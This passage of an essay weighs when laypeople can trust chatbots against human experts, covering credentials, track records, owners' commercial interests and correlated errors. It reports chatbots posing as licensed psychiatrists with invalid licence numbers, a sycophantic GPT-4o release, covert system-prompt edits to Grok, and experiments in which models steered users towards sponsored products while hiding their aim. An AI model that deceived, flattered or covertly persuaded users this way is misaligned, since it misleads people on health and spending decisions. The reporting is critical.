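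Participants who read about the scientist using an LLM gave much lower ratings for trust, moral acceptability and expected accuracy than those who read about the PhD student. Trust was 0.80 standard deviations lower, a larger gap than the roughly half a standard deviation by which people rated ChatGPT below the nurse, or a chatbot below a professor. A randomly chosen participant who read about the PhD student would express more trust than one who read about the LLM about 71% of the time. Moral acceptability was 0.78 standard deviations lower and expected accuracy 0.85 lower, and the pattern held at each of the five stages.

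So a respected scientist's name did not make up for the use of an LLM. It may have helped a little, but the experiment didn't test this, because no one rated work by an LLM with nobody in charge of it. The experiment also doesn't establish that people were worried about accountability. Trust was strongly correlated with expected accuracy (0.80). When Niszczota and Conway compared participants who expected equally accurate results, the drop in trust shrank to 0.15 standard deviations, about a fifth of its original size. The simplest explanation is that people thought the LLM would do the work badly and blamed the scientist for choosing it. They may instead have disapproved first and lowered their accuracy ratings to match, since they gave all three ratings together.

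Niszczota and Conway suggest that if doubts about accuracy explain the result, the penalty should fade as people come to think better of LLMs. Only 38% of the participants had ever used ChatGPT, so their answers may not reflect the opinions of people who now use a chatbot every day. The gap between participants who read about a human helper and those who read about an LLM would probably have been smaller if the human had been a careless assistant instead of a PhD student. The scientist worked in economics, finance and psychology, and attitudes could differ for a field such as astrophysics, where people expect scientists to rely heavily on computers.

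Whatever its cause, the penalty gives scientists a reputational reason to hide their use of AI. The researcher in the experiment disclosed the help, as leading journals ask, and lost trust for it. A colleague who says nothing keeps that trust unless someone notices, and it is hard to prove that an LLM drafted a literature review. It also gets harder to say who answers for the result as the AI's share of the work grows. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) divides research into five kinds by how much of it AI does. It lists a human as accountable in four of them, but for the fifth, in which AI does everything from the idea to the final paper, it lists accountability as "Unclear".

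## How a layperson tells which source is competent

Penalties for false claims give a source a reason to be careful, but a careful source can still be ignorant. Suppose the man with the memory capsules asks the chatbot again a month later. The company has updated the model, and its answer is now that the capsules probably help. The nutrition scientist still thinks they are a waste of money. The two sources contradict each other, and the man cannot judge the trials himself.

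In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice in this position can have good grounds for believing one source over another while remaining a novice. John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind, which Goldman thinks goes too far. The man lacks the scientist's reasons for her opinion of the capsules, but he may have his own reasons to think hers are good. The problem goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

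Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use.

| Evidence | For the nutrition scientist | For the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Her reasons, and how she meets objections | Reasons on request, for almost any position |
| Agreement of other experts | Colleagues who share her view | Other chatbots that give the same answer |
| Credentials | Her degrees and university post | Scores on examinations and tests |
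| Interests and biases | Her shares and research funding | The commercial interests of its maker |
| Track record | Past answers that proved right | Test results, and the user's own experience |

Agreement among sources is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes, and a source's interests depend largely on who owns or pays it. Arguments, credentials and track records are more direct evidence of competence.

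### Arguments and fluency

Goldman calls a statement esoteric when a novice cannot check it from his own knowledge, and exoteric when he can. Nearly everything that matters about the capsules is esoteric to the man, including whether a trial with 60 participants could have detected an effect. So he can seldom judge a conclusion by following the argument for it, but he can still see how experts respond to each other. If one expert answers all her rival's objections and the rival never answers hers, Goldman thinks the novice can take this as an inconclusive sign that she knows more.

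The man could set up such a dispute by typing the scientist's objections into the chatbot. But an LLM can produce a rebuttal to almost anything, and a sycophantic one may just concede. The outcome may depend more on how he words the objections than on which source is right.

Goldman adds that a quick, smooth reply may suggest mastery, though he considers such signs much weaker evidence, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people can sell it at a high price. The warning applies to chatbots because developers train them partly on which answers people prefer, and people like polish.

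Fluency is some evidence of competence in a person, because someone who talks easily about placebo groups has usually spent time learning about them. An LLM writes just as easily about subjects on which its answers are often wrong. A sign of competence helps only if it is more common among right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a human adviser is right 70% of the time, and speaks fluently in 80% of the cases where he is right and 30% of those where he is wrong. Hearing him speak fluently should raise a listener's confidence in his answer from 70% to about 86%. If a chatbot is also right 70% of the time, but 99% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones are fluent, fluency should raise confidence only to about 70.2%.

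Experiments suggest that laypeople do not discount fluency in this way. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Shruthi Shekar and colleagues asked 300 people without medical expertise to rate answers to health questions. Doctors on an online platform had written some of the answers, and an LLM had written the others. Physicians sorted the LLM's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the LLM's. They rated the LLM's accurate answers above the doctors' answers and its inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors', and they said they were likely to follow the inaccurate advice. The higher ratings for accurate LLM answers hint at some sensitivity to quality, but anyone choosing an adviser by these ratings would have treated the inaccurate answers as equal to a doctor's.

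The LLM was old, and current models make fewer mistakes. But the remaining errors are not necessarily easier to spot, and may be harder if developers fix the obvious ones first. Participants also had only the text to go on, whereas people at home can ask someone else.

The wording of an LLM's answers could be a better guide to their accuracy. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read an LLM's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

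### Degrees, licences and test scores

Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement among experts. Examiners award a doctorate when they are satisfied that the candidate knows the field's basic facts and has mastered the methods they consider essential. The man can't judge the nutrition scientist's knowledge, but he can find out that people who could judge it approved.

A degree covers one person in one field, and the university that granted it can take it back. In 2004 the University of Konstanz withdrew the doctorate of Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist who had fabricated data after earning it. Doctors also need a licence, which a medical board can suspend. Most scientists do not need a licence, so their credentials protect the public less than doctors' do. Some titles give no protection, so a title helps a layperson only if they know what protection it carries. In Britain, for example,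 anyone can call themselves a nutritionist, but the law reserves "dietitian" for registered practitioners.

LLMs can pass written examinations in medicine, law and many other fields, but a pass is weaker evidence of competence for an LLM than for a person. An examination tests a small part of what a doctor needs to know. Examiners infer the rest from her years of supervised clinical training, and from the fact that people who can answer hard questions can usually answer easy ones. An LLM has had no such clinical training, and it can fail an easy question after getting a hard one right. Its training text may also have included the exam questions or similar ones.

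Even an accurate score can mislead someone who does not know what it was compared with. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass. Eric Martínez found that the comparison group included many people who had already failed the exam. He estimated that the same score was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and about the 48th among those who passed. Newer models do better, but their scores need the same scrutiny.

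Developers also compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The score is usually the share that a model gets right, and the man's question may be unlike most of those in the set. If a chatbot gets 180 of 200 nutrition questions right, its maker can report 90%. But it may have got 145 of 150 textbook questions right and only 35 of 50 questions about supplements. The 70% score on supplements would be a better guide for his question about capsules.

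Benchmarks usually test a model on complete, well-worded questions, which the public seldom asks. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. LLMs given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same LLMs named one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Users left out details and sometimes passed over a correct suggestion. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing details. But the result shows that a model's score when tested alone can be a very poor estimate of how well people will do when they use it.

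A score also applies only to the version of a model that was tested. The nutrition scientist's doctorate remains good evidence from year to year because her knowledge changes slowly, whereas the man's chatbot reversed its answer after an update. A score also doesn't cover questions outside the tested range, which the chatbot answers just as fluently. Telling people what a system was built for may not help much, since Americans rated an "AI nurse" trained on medical data no higher than ChatGPT.

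### Chatbots with false licences

Some chatbots claim credentials that do not exist. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, whose platform, Character.AI, lets users create and talk to chatbot characters. The suit alleges, according to National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026), that a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and found a character called Emilie, whose credentials included medical school at Imperial College London and licences in Britain and Pennsylvania. When he said he felt sad and tired, the chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. It also gave him an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. By 17 April users had interacted with Emilie more than 45,500 times, according to TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI*.

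The problem extends beyond one company. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five other role-playing and companion sites gave a reporter false Pennsylvania licence numbers. Because the reporter sometimes had to enter a description to create the doctor, the test is better evidence of how readily such chatbots pose as doctors than of how often people mistake one for a real doctor.

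A human impostor risks prosecution, so a person's claim to hold a licence is some evidence even before anyone checks it. A chatbot can produce a licence number as easily as any other string of digits, so the number helps only people who look it up.

Pennsylvania's suit relies on an existing law against posing as a licensed doctor. Several states have also passed laws against presenting an AI system as licensed to practise healthcare, as Mondaq's *Character Flaw* notes. California's version, AB 489, took effect in January 2026. Other laws restrict AI therapy itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as of 10 November.

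Laws against false titles remove a misleading sign of competence but don't supply a reliable one. They also hardly affect a general chatbot that answers health questions without claiming a title. Florida's attorney general makes a broader argument in his suit of 1 June 2026, which claims that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT in a way that made people think it could diagnose medical conditions.

### Licences for software and registers for auditors

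Some lawmakers would let software hold its own licence. Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill in Congress in January 2025 that would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, if the state authorised it and the federal drug regulator had cleared it. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which Doctronic's software renews some routine prescriptions and doctors check its early decisions.

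A licence suits a program with one narrow task fairly well. Regulators can define the task, test the program on it and forbid anything else, much as the rules of a profession limit what a nurse may do. Withdrawing the licence would stop every copy at once. Deciding what the licence should cover is harder. If it covers a single version, the developer needs a new examination for every update. If it covers the product, it will soon cover versions that nobody has examined. A general chatbot is harder to license because it has no single task to define and test.

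On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813, described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. From 1 January 2029 anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in the state must register. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity, and they must show their registration number in advertisements. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier for organisations that demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks.

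California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, brought some deadlines forward. The state must publish the criteria for the higher tier by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The June text of AB 1405, which CalMatters published, would also let the public report misconduct by a registered auditor.

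Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argues in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the state cannot let industry "simply grade its own homework". Independent auditors should help with that, but the register will not help the man decide about his capsules, because it lists auditors and no AI systems. The audits examine whether a company has the internal controls that state law requires, and neither law obliges a company to commission one. Goldman calls people who rate the expertise of others "meta-experts". California is setting standards for meta-experts before anyone has settled what they should measure for the public.

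### Track records, and who reads them

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. A novice can use one without being an expert because some claims that only experts can assess now will later be easy for anyone to check. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can look up and see. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can tell that the mechanic's repair worked. A mechanic who keeps choosing the right repair from many possible ones is unlikely to be guessing.

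The man has a record of this kind for the chatbot, since its train times and recipes have been right. But if he takes the capsules for a month and his memory seems sharper, he still won't know whether they worked, because he may have expected an improvement or slept better. His everyday experience with the chatbot tells him how it does on questions that are easy to check, but little about how it does on the rest. The same limit applies to a railway clerk who knows the timetable, but people don't usually ask her about supplements, whereas they can ask a chatbot about both in the same window.

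Defenders of AI can reply that its track record could be better documented than any scientist's. A tester can put the same 10,000 questions to a chatbot, publish every answer, and repeat the test a month later. Nobody records how often the nutrition scientist's advice to her friends' relatives is right, and her list of publications shows only what she has studied. The reply is correct as far as it goes, since someone who reads independent tests of the current model, broken down by subject, may know more about the chatbot's accuracy than anyone knows about the scientist's.

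There is little sign that the public reads such tests. Few people check even the sources of Google's AI summaries, and working through a technical report takes far more effort. But hardly anyone reads a scientist's papers before believing her either. People rely on a university or an employer to judge her work and sum up that judgement in a title. Car buyers similarly look at the number of stars in a crash-test rating and leave the data to the testers. A comparable rating for chatbots would have to come from an independent body, give a separate score for each subject, and expire when the model changed. Until such a rating exists, the better-documented record mainly helps specialists.

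### Whether public opinion makes an expert

About a third of American adults asked a chatbot for health information in the past year, according to a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF. If being trusted were part of being an expert, that would be some evidence of the chatbots' expertise. Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik defend a similar view of human experts, arguing that in matters affecting the public, such as vaccination, nobody has expert authority unless the public sees reason to trust them.

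Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, disagrees. Someone with a better view of an event is better placed to describe it whether or not others believe him, and the prophet Cassandra was right although nobody listened to her. Watson also imagines people who read old defenders of the theory that bad air causes disease and find them humbler and more honest than defenders of germ theory. The view he rejects implies that these people should believe the bad-air theorists. He thinks expertise comes from training, independent review and the scrutiny of peers, and that the public's opinion adds nothing to it. He seems right on this point. If everyone stopped trusting the nutrition scientist tomorrow, she would know as much about the trials as before, and a chatbot does not become more accurate when another million people sign up.

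Watson thinks laypeople should suspend judgement when experts in a field disagree. But only a genuine expert's opinion can cancel out another's on a question within the field. The scientist has been through training and peer scrutiny, and the man has no comparable assurance about the chatbot. So the chatbot's updated answer alone is not enough reason to drop her advice, though it might be a reason to ask her whether new trials have come out.

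Watson is pessimistic about lists like Goldman's. He accepts that credentials, track records and a confident manner can help people choose an accountant or a carpenter, but he thinks these signs become less reliable as the stakes rise, partly because technology makes it easy for non-experts to mimic experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and proposes giving up Goldman's problem. Watson himself suggests that laypeople form relationships with experts in neighbouring fields, who can make judgements that laypeople can't.

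For the man, that might be his pharmacist. She can ask the chatbot about drugs she knows well and see how often it is right, a check the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. The man can then rely on her verdict, though it would apply better to drugs than to diets and would go out of date when the company updated the model. If he knows nobody suitable, Watson advises suspending judgement. That is much harder for someone who has to decide this week whether to start a treatment than for someone wondering about a jar of capsules.

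## Who owns the source and what the owner wants

A source may know the right answer and still have a reason to give a different one. If the nutrition scientist had recommended the memory capsules, the man would have wanted to know whether their maker paid for her research. With the chatbot, he would have to ask about the company that runs it, which has investors to satisfy and may also have advertisers.

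### How industry money affects trust in scientists

People tend to believe university scientists more than scientists who work for companies or take company money. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018) sums up earlier studies from three countries. Australians trusted scientists with private funding less than those with public university funding. British people were less likely to believe findings from the private sector, and Americans were more confident that a new drug was safe when a university had paid for the safety research. The paper's own experiments found that accusing a scientist of a conflict of interest changed people's attitudes to his claim, but accusing him of sloppy work or a poor education did not.

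In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025), Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues measured how much a conflict of interest lowers trust in research. In autumn 2023 they described nine research findings to economists and to a representative sample of 1,500 US adults. Participants said how much they believed each finding, then learned of a possible conflict of interest and said how it changed their trust. On average, a conflict lowered trust by 28%. Among the general public, trust in economics findings fell by 34%. For a drug test and a chemical test, trust fell by 42% to 44% among both economists and the public.

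These percentages depend on the researchers' decision to count "somewhat" less trust as a 20% drop and "seriously" less trust as a 50% drop. When they asked an LLM to do the conversion, it gave 50% and 75%, which would have made the drops larger.

The size of a consulting fee mattered less than one might expect. A fee of $10,000 lowered trust by 37%, and a fee of $1 million lowered it by 44%. Control over the research could matter more. Trust fell by 52% when a company supplied the data for a study and kept the right to review the paper, but rose by 12% when the company gave up that right.

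Disclosing industry funding doesn't lower trust in every group. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a 2019 experiment, 393 Dutch psychiatrists rated the credibility of a clinical trial summary. Those who read that industry had funded the trial gave the summary 4.64, and those who did not gave it 4.76, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The psychiatrists may have assumed that a drug company had paid for the trial even when the summary didn't mention it.

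The public has good reason to trust industry-funded research somewhat less. Barrios and colleagues combined the meta-analyses that reputable medical journals published between 1998 and 2023, and report that industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times more likely than others to find a significant result that benefited the sponsor. The gap was much larger in observational studies than in randomised trials, which leave researchers fewer choices. Barrios and colleagues think motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by the conclusion one hopes for, fits the survey results better than the idea that scientists sell their findings.

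### When nearly every source belongs to a company

The discount helps people choose between scientists. If a scientist who works for the capsules' maker praises them and a university scientist does not, the man has a reason to side with the university scientist. He can't choose between chatbots this way, because companies own nearly all the widely used ones. Two Swiss universities helped release an LLM called Apertus in 2025, but far fewer people use it than ChatGPT.

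Someone could discount what every chatbot says because companies own them. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

The public also rates the people who build AI lower than other scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, 2025) asked national samples of US adults the same questions about AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. The table gives some of the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The figures for climate scientists come from November 2023 and the others from February 2025.

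| Rating | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |

AI scientists scored 0.26 points lower than scientists in general on competence and 0.59 lower on trustworthiness. Respondents seem to have doubted AI scientists' intentions more than their skill, which is also how people react to scientists with industry funding. The ratings had hardly changed since February 2024, when AI scientists scored 2.99 on trustworthiness and scientists in general scored 3.60. Across all the questions, liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with 0.85 points higher for scientists in general.

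These ratings are of people, not AI systems, and the respondents may have pictured academics, company engineers or famous executives. The public may think better of the product than of its makers. Landrum and colleagues' participants rated ChatGPT's honesty above the midpoint of the scale, whereas AI scientists scored almost exactly at the midpoint for trustworthiness. The samples and questions differed, so this is only a hint that people can distrust an AI company and still believe its chatbot. Whether they should believe it depends partly on how the company can change the answers.

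### How an owner can shape the answers

A sponsor can pay a scientist, choose which data she sees or ask to review her paper, but it can't change her opinion directly. A chatbot's owner can change its answers directly by training the model to win users' approval, adding instructions after training, or selling advertisers a place in the conversation.

Because developers train LLMs partly on people's ratings of their answers, the models learn to give answers people like. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. Training on such preferences can produce a model that flatters its users, as happened with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. On 2 May the company explained that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together with other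 changes, had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other evaluations looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

A simplified example shows how adding an approval signal to training can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the chatbot can tell the man either that the capsules probably don't work or that his brother was right to recommend them. The candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, and the flattering answer scores 0.6 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval. If training gives approval a weight of *w* and accuracy the remaining 1 − *w*, the candid answer's total is 0.9 − 0.4*w* and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. A company that wants to please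 its users can therefore train a chatbot to flatter them without meaning to, by giving approval a little too much weight.

An owner can also change a chatbot without retraining it. In every conversation, most chatbots follow written instructions, called a system prompt, that users don't normally see. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

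One instruction to Grok was easy to notice because it led Grok to answer questions nobody had asked. An earlier one was less conspicuous. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. An instruction to speak well of one brand of supplement would be even harder to discover, since it would affect only answers to questions about supplements, where mentioning the brand would be on topic.

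### Advertising in chatbots

Paid placement is the newest of these influences. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States early in 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reported that the October expansion brought the total to 89 countries. More than 100,000 advertisers had used the ads by then, and in August OpenAI had put its advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. The ads appear only on the free plan and on Go, a low-priced subscription. AdExchanger's *Google's AI Ad Losses Are Meta's Gain* reported in November that Google and Microsoft have also put ads into their conversational search products. Anthropic still rules out ads in Claude.

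OpenAI says ads do not influence what ChatGPT tells people. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* describes a separate LLM that summarises the conversation, looks for ads that might help the user, and only then considers their value to advertisers. OpenAI also says it keeps ads out of sensitive conversations, including those about a user's health. It is unclear whether a question about memory capsules would count. OpenAI trains its models to distinguish people discussing their own mental health problems, who should see no ads, from people learning about mental illness in general, who might.

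Ads in ChatGPT have become harder to tell from answers. They first appeared in shaded boxes, but by late October the boxes were gone and the ads were text that looked much like an ordinary response, according to AdExchanger's *So Begins ChatGPT's Endless Ad Iterations; YouTube Affiliates With AliExpress*. In September OpenAI also began testing ads that let people who click them talk to an agent sponsored by the advertiser (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). The agent works for the advertiser, but users reach it from a conversation with a chatbot that supposedly does not.

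If a company let advertisers influence the answers, the models would probably comply. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites an experiment with 23 leading models in which the operator's instructions gently nudged them towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended it. The paper's own tests suggest that users can defend themselves by adding a short request for a table, which made 12 models less likely to recommend the sponsored option. But people who trust the chatbot's first answer have no particular reason to ask for a table.

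### Whether users notice sponsored answers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well a chatbot could steer people towards sponsored products. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, which they could later keep or exchange for a dollar. A random fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. One group used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models.

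Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed nothing scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
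| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot with instructions to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Position alone made little difference to how often people chose sponsored books. Persuasion in the chatbot's own words nearly tripled that rate, and only 22.3% of the people it tried to persuade noticed any steering. Those who noticed could usually name the books it was promoting. The chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its aim, but people still chose sponsored books far more often than they did with the search page.

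The warning and labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. By contrast, disclosing scientists' conflicts of interest cut the American public's stated trust by a third or more. The two results are not strictly comparable, because a person can say she trusts a source less and still follow it. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have connected the label with the chatbot's advice. They may have known that the publisher paid for a book's position without suspecting that it also paid for the chatbot's praise.

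When the researchers told the participants which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups. Most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it. But a sponsored novel may be as enjoyable as any other, whereas the capsules either improve memory or don't. People might resist sponsored advice more when it concerns their health, or they might resist it less because they know less about the subject. The experiment compared a chatbot with a search page, so it doesn't show whether a human adviser with the same instructions would have been as persuasive.

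An earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), put personalised ads inside a chatbot's answers. More than half of the users did not notice the disclosure that the answers were sponsored. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references, and one said that the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources". The German viewers who watched an AI system discuss supplements also trusted it most when it cited sources, so an advertiser's link can raise trust in an answer that the advertising has compromised.

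### The chatbot as a salesperson

In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) propose that people should think of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople working towards the aims of the organisation that runs them, rather than as assistants or companions. Research on selling finds that good salespeople listen, adapt to the customer and know the product. Chatbots reproduce these skills through fluent, attentive conversation but, unlike human salespeople, are not morally accountable. Gulati and Oliver also think that more openness might reduce trust in chatbots, because people who learn about a system's error rates and its use of personal data may stop seeing it as competent and so trust it less.

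The comparison is useful because it draws attention to the owner. A sensible customer can learn a lot about engines from a car dealer and still not take his word on whether to buy the car. The man could likewise accept the chatbot's account of how memory trials work but be more careful about any product it recommends.

A car buyer knows that the dealer wants to sell him a car, but a man who asks a chatbot about capsules doesn't know what its owner wants from the exchange. On most questions the owner may want nothing. A company has no obvious interest in misreporting a train time, for example. Gulati and Oliver write that owners' aims are rarely aligned with users' well-being, but they don't measure how often the two conflict, and they call for research on the gap.

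A defender of the companies would say that they sell accuracy, so a company whose chatbot misled users for money would lose them to a rival. OpenAI's head of monetisation, Benji Shomair, makes a version of this argument in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. He says the company puts user trust first, value to users second and value to advertisers third, and that the third will follow from the first two. Some customers do seem to care. Anthropic mocked ads in chatbots during the 2026 Super Bowl, and daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, though any Super Bowl campaign might have raised downloads.

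This argument is strongest where customers can tell whether an answer is right. A programmer soon finds out if the code she asked for doesn't run, so a company that sells to programmers has to care about accuracy. The man can't check answers to questions like his, so the company gains more from answers that please him. OpenAI's test users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. The man may also be on the free plan, in which case the company earns money from advertisers or hopes he will subscribe later.

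Promises about advertising can also change. Sam Altman called ads a "last resort" for OpenAI in 2024, and ChatGPT was showing them less than two years later. Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas* doubts that Anthropic will keep refusing ads now that it has public shareholders and about $895 billion in commitments for computing and infrastructure. It compares Anthropic with Netflix, which dismissed advertising for years before introducing it in 2022, the year its share price sank. The forecast comes from people in the advertising trade, who would be glad to see it come true, but it is a reason not to assume that a company's current policy on ads will last.

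### Who can contradict the owner

A scientist with industry funding has colleagues with other funders, who can publish results that contradict hers and study the effect of the money. TABLE, which summarises research on food, describes a review of 500 studies of meat and health from 2014 to 2023. Seventy-eight of them reported that the meat industry was involved, and those studies were 16 times more likely to reach favourable conclusions about eating meat. The reviewers could discover this because the studies reported their industry ties and there were 422 others to compare them with.

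Conflicts of interest are harder to detect in a chatbot's answer than in a scientific paper. The answer doesn't list the interests that shaped it, and comparing rival chatbots reveals only some biases. If ChatGPT praised one airline much more than Claude did, people would ask why. But the companies all want users to like their products, so every chatbot might flatter them, and a comparison would miss it.

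In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of Americans said they trusted research findings more when the data were open to the public, and 52% when an independent committee had reviewed them. AI companies could offer similar checks by publishing the instructions they give their chatbots, as xAI promised to do after the Grok incident, and by letting outsiders test each new version. Published instructions would reveal an instruction about Musk or a favoured airline, but not a tendency the model picked up in training.

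Advertising requires a different kind of openness. To repeat the meat study on chatbots, a reviewer would have to know which answers, if any, advertisers had paid to influence, and only the company that sold the placements would have a complete record of that.

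## One model answering millions of people

Agreement between sources is good evidence only when they could have disagreed. If ten nutrition scientists from different universities told the man with the memory capsules to save his money, he would have a better reason to believe it than if only one had. But if he and nine neighbours asked the same chatbot, they would learn little more from its ten replies than from the first.

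### Why agreement among scientists is evidence

In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes argues that scientific claims deserve trust when they have survived criticism from people with different backgrounds, methods and interests. Individual scientists need not be impartial, because their rivals will look for their mistakes. She gives the example of Edward Clarke, a Harvard doctor who claimed in 1873 that higher education damaged women's fertility. Mary Putnam Jacobi, one of the few female doctors of the time, criticised his thin evidence and collected better data. A profession made up entirely of men like Clarke might have agreed with him, but its agreement would have been little evidence that he was right.

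Goldman lists agreement among experts as evidence a novice can use, but he warns against simply counting how many agree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Someone who knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more by hearing it from 1,000 followers, because they would repeat it whether it was true or false. A second opinion adds evidence only if it is more likely to match the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. So a colleague who trained with the nutrition scientist can still add evidence if she would sometimes catch the scientist's mistakes.

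Scientists are less independent than this ideal suggests. In *Below the Surface*, Sobkowicz (2026) describes a field experiment in which grant reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower scores, which teaches researchers to conform. He also points out that scientists rarely repeat each other's studies. A large psychology project that did so reproduced only 36 of 97 published results. But other laboratories found these failures by repeating the work, a check that 1,000 more conversations with the same chatbot could not have provided.

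### What eleven advisers are worth

Suppose eleven advisers each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will be right about 92% of the time, so following it is much safer than asking one adviser. If the eleven are copies of one model that always give the same answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

Most groups of advisers fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe how far two advisers err together with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If every pair in a group of *n* advisers has the same correlation, the group is worth

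*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent advisers. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average tends to stray. Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the variance by *n*. Correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, because the shared part of the errors does not cancel. With eleven advisers and a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives 11/7, or about 1.6. Recruiting more advisers would hardly help, since the total can never exceed 1/*r*. Even a million advisers with a correlation of 0.6 are worth fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

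| Correlation between errors | What eleven advisers are worth | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 92% |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 88% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 79% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

The last column assumes the advisers all copy one source on a share *r* of the questions and judge independently on the rest. Other patterns of shared error would give different majorities. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, apply the same formula to AI systems and warn that it measures lost information and does not predict how often a majority will be right.

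### A thousand people with the same question

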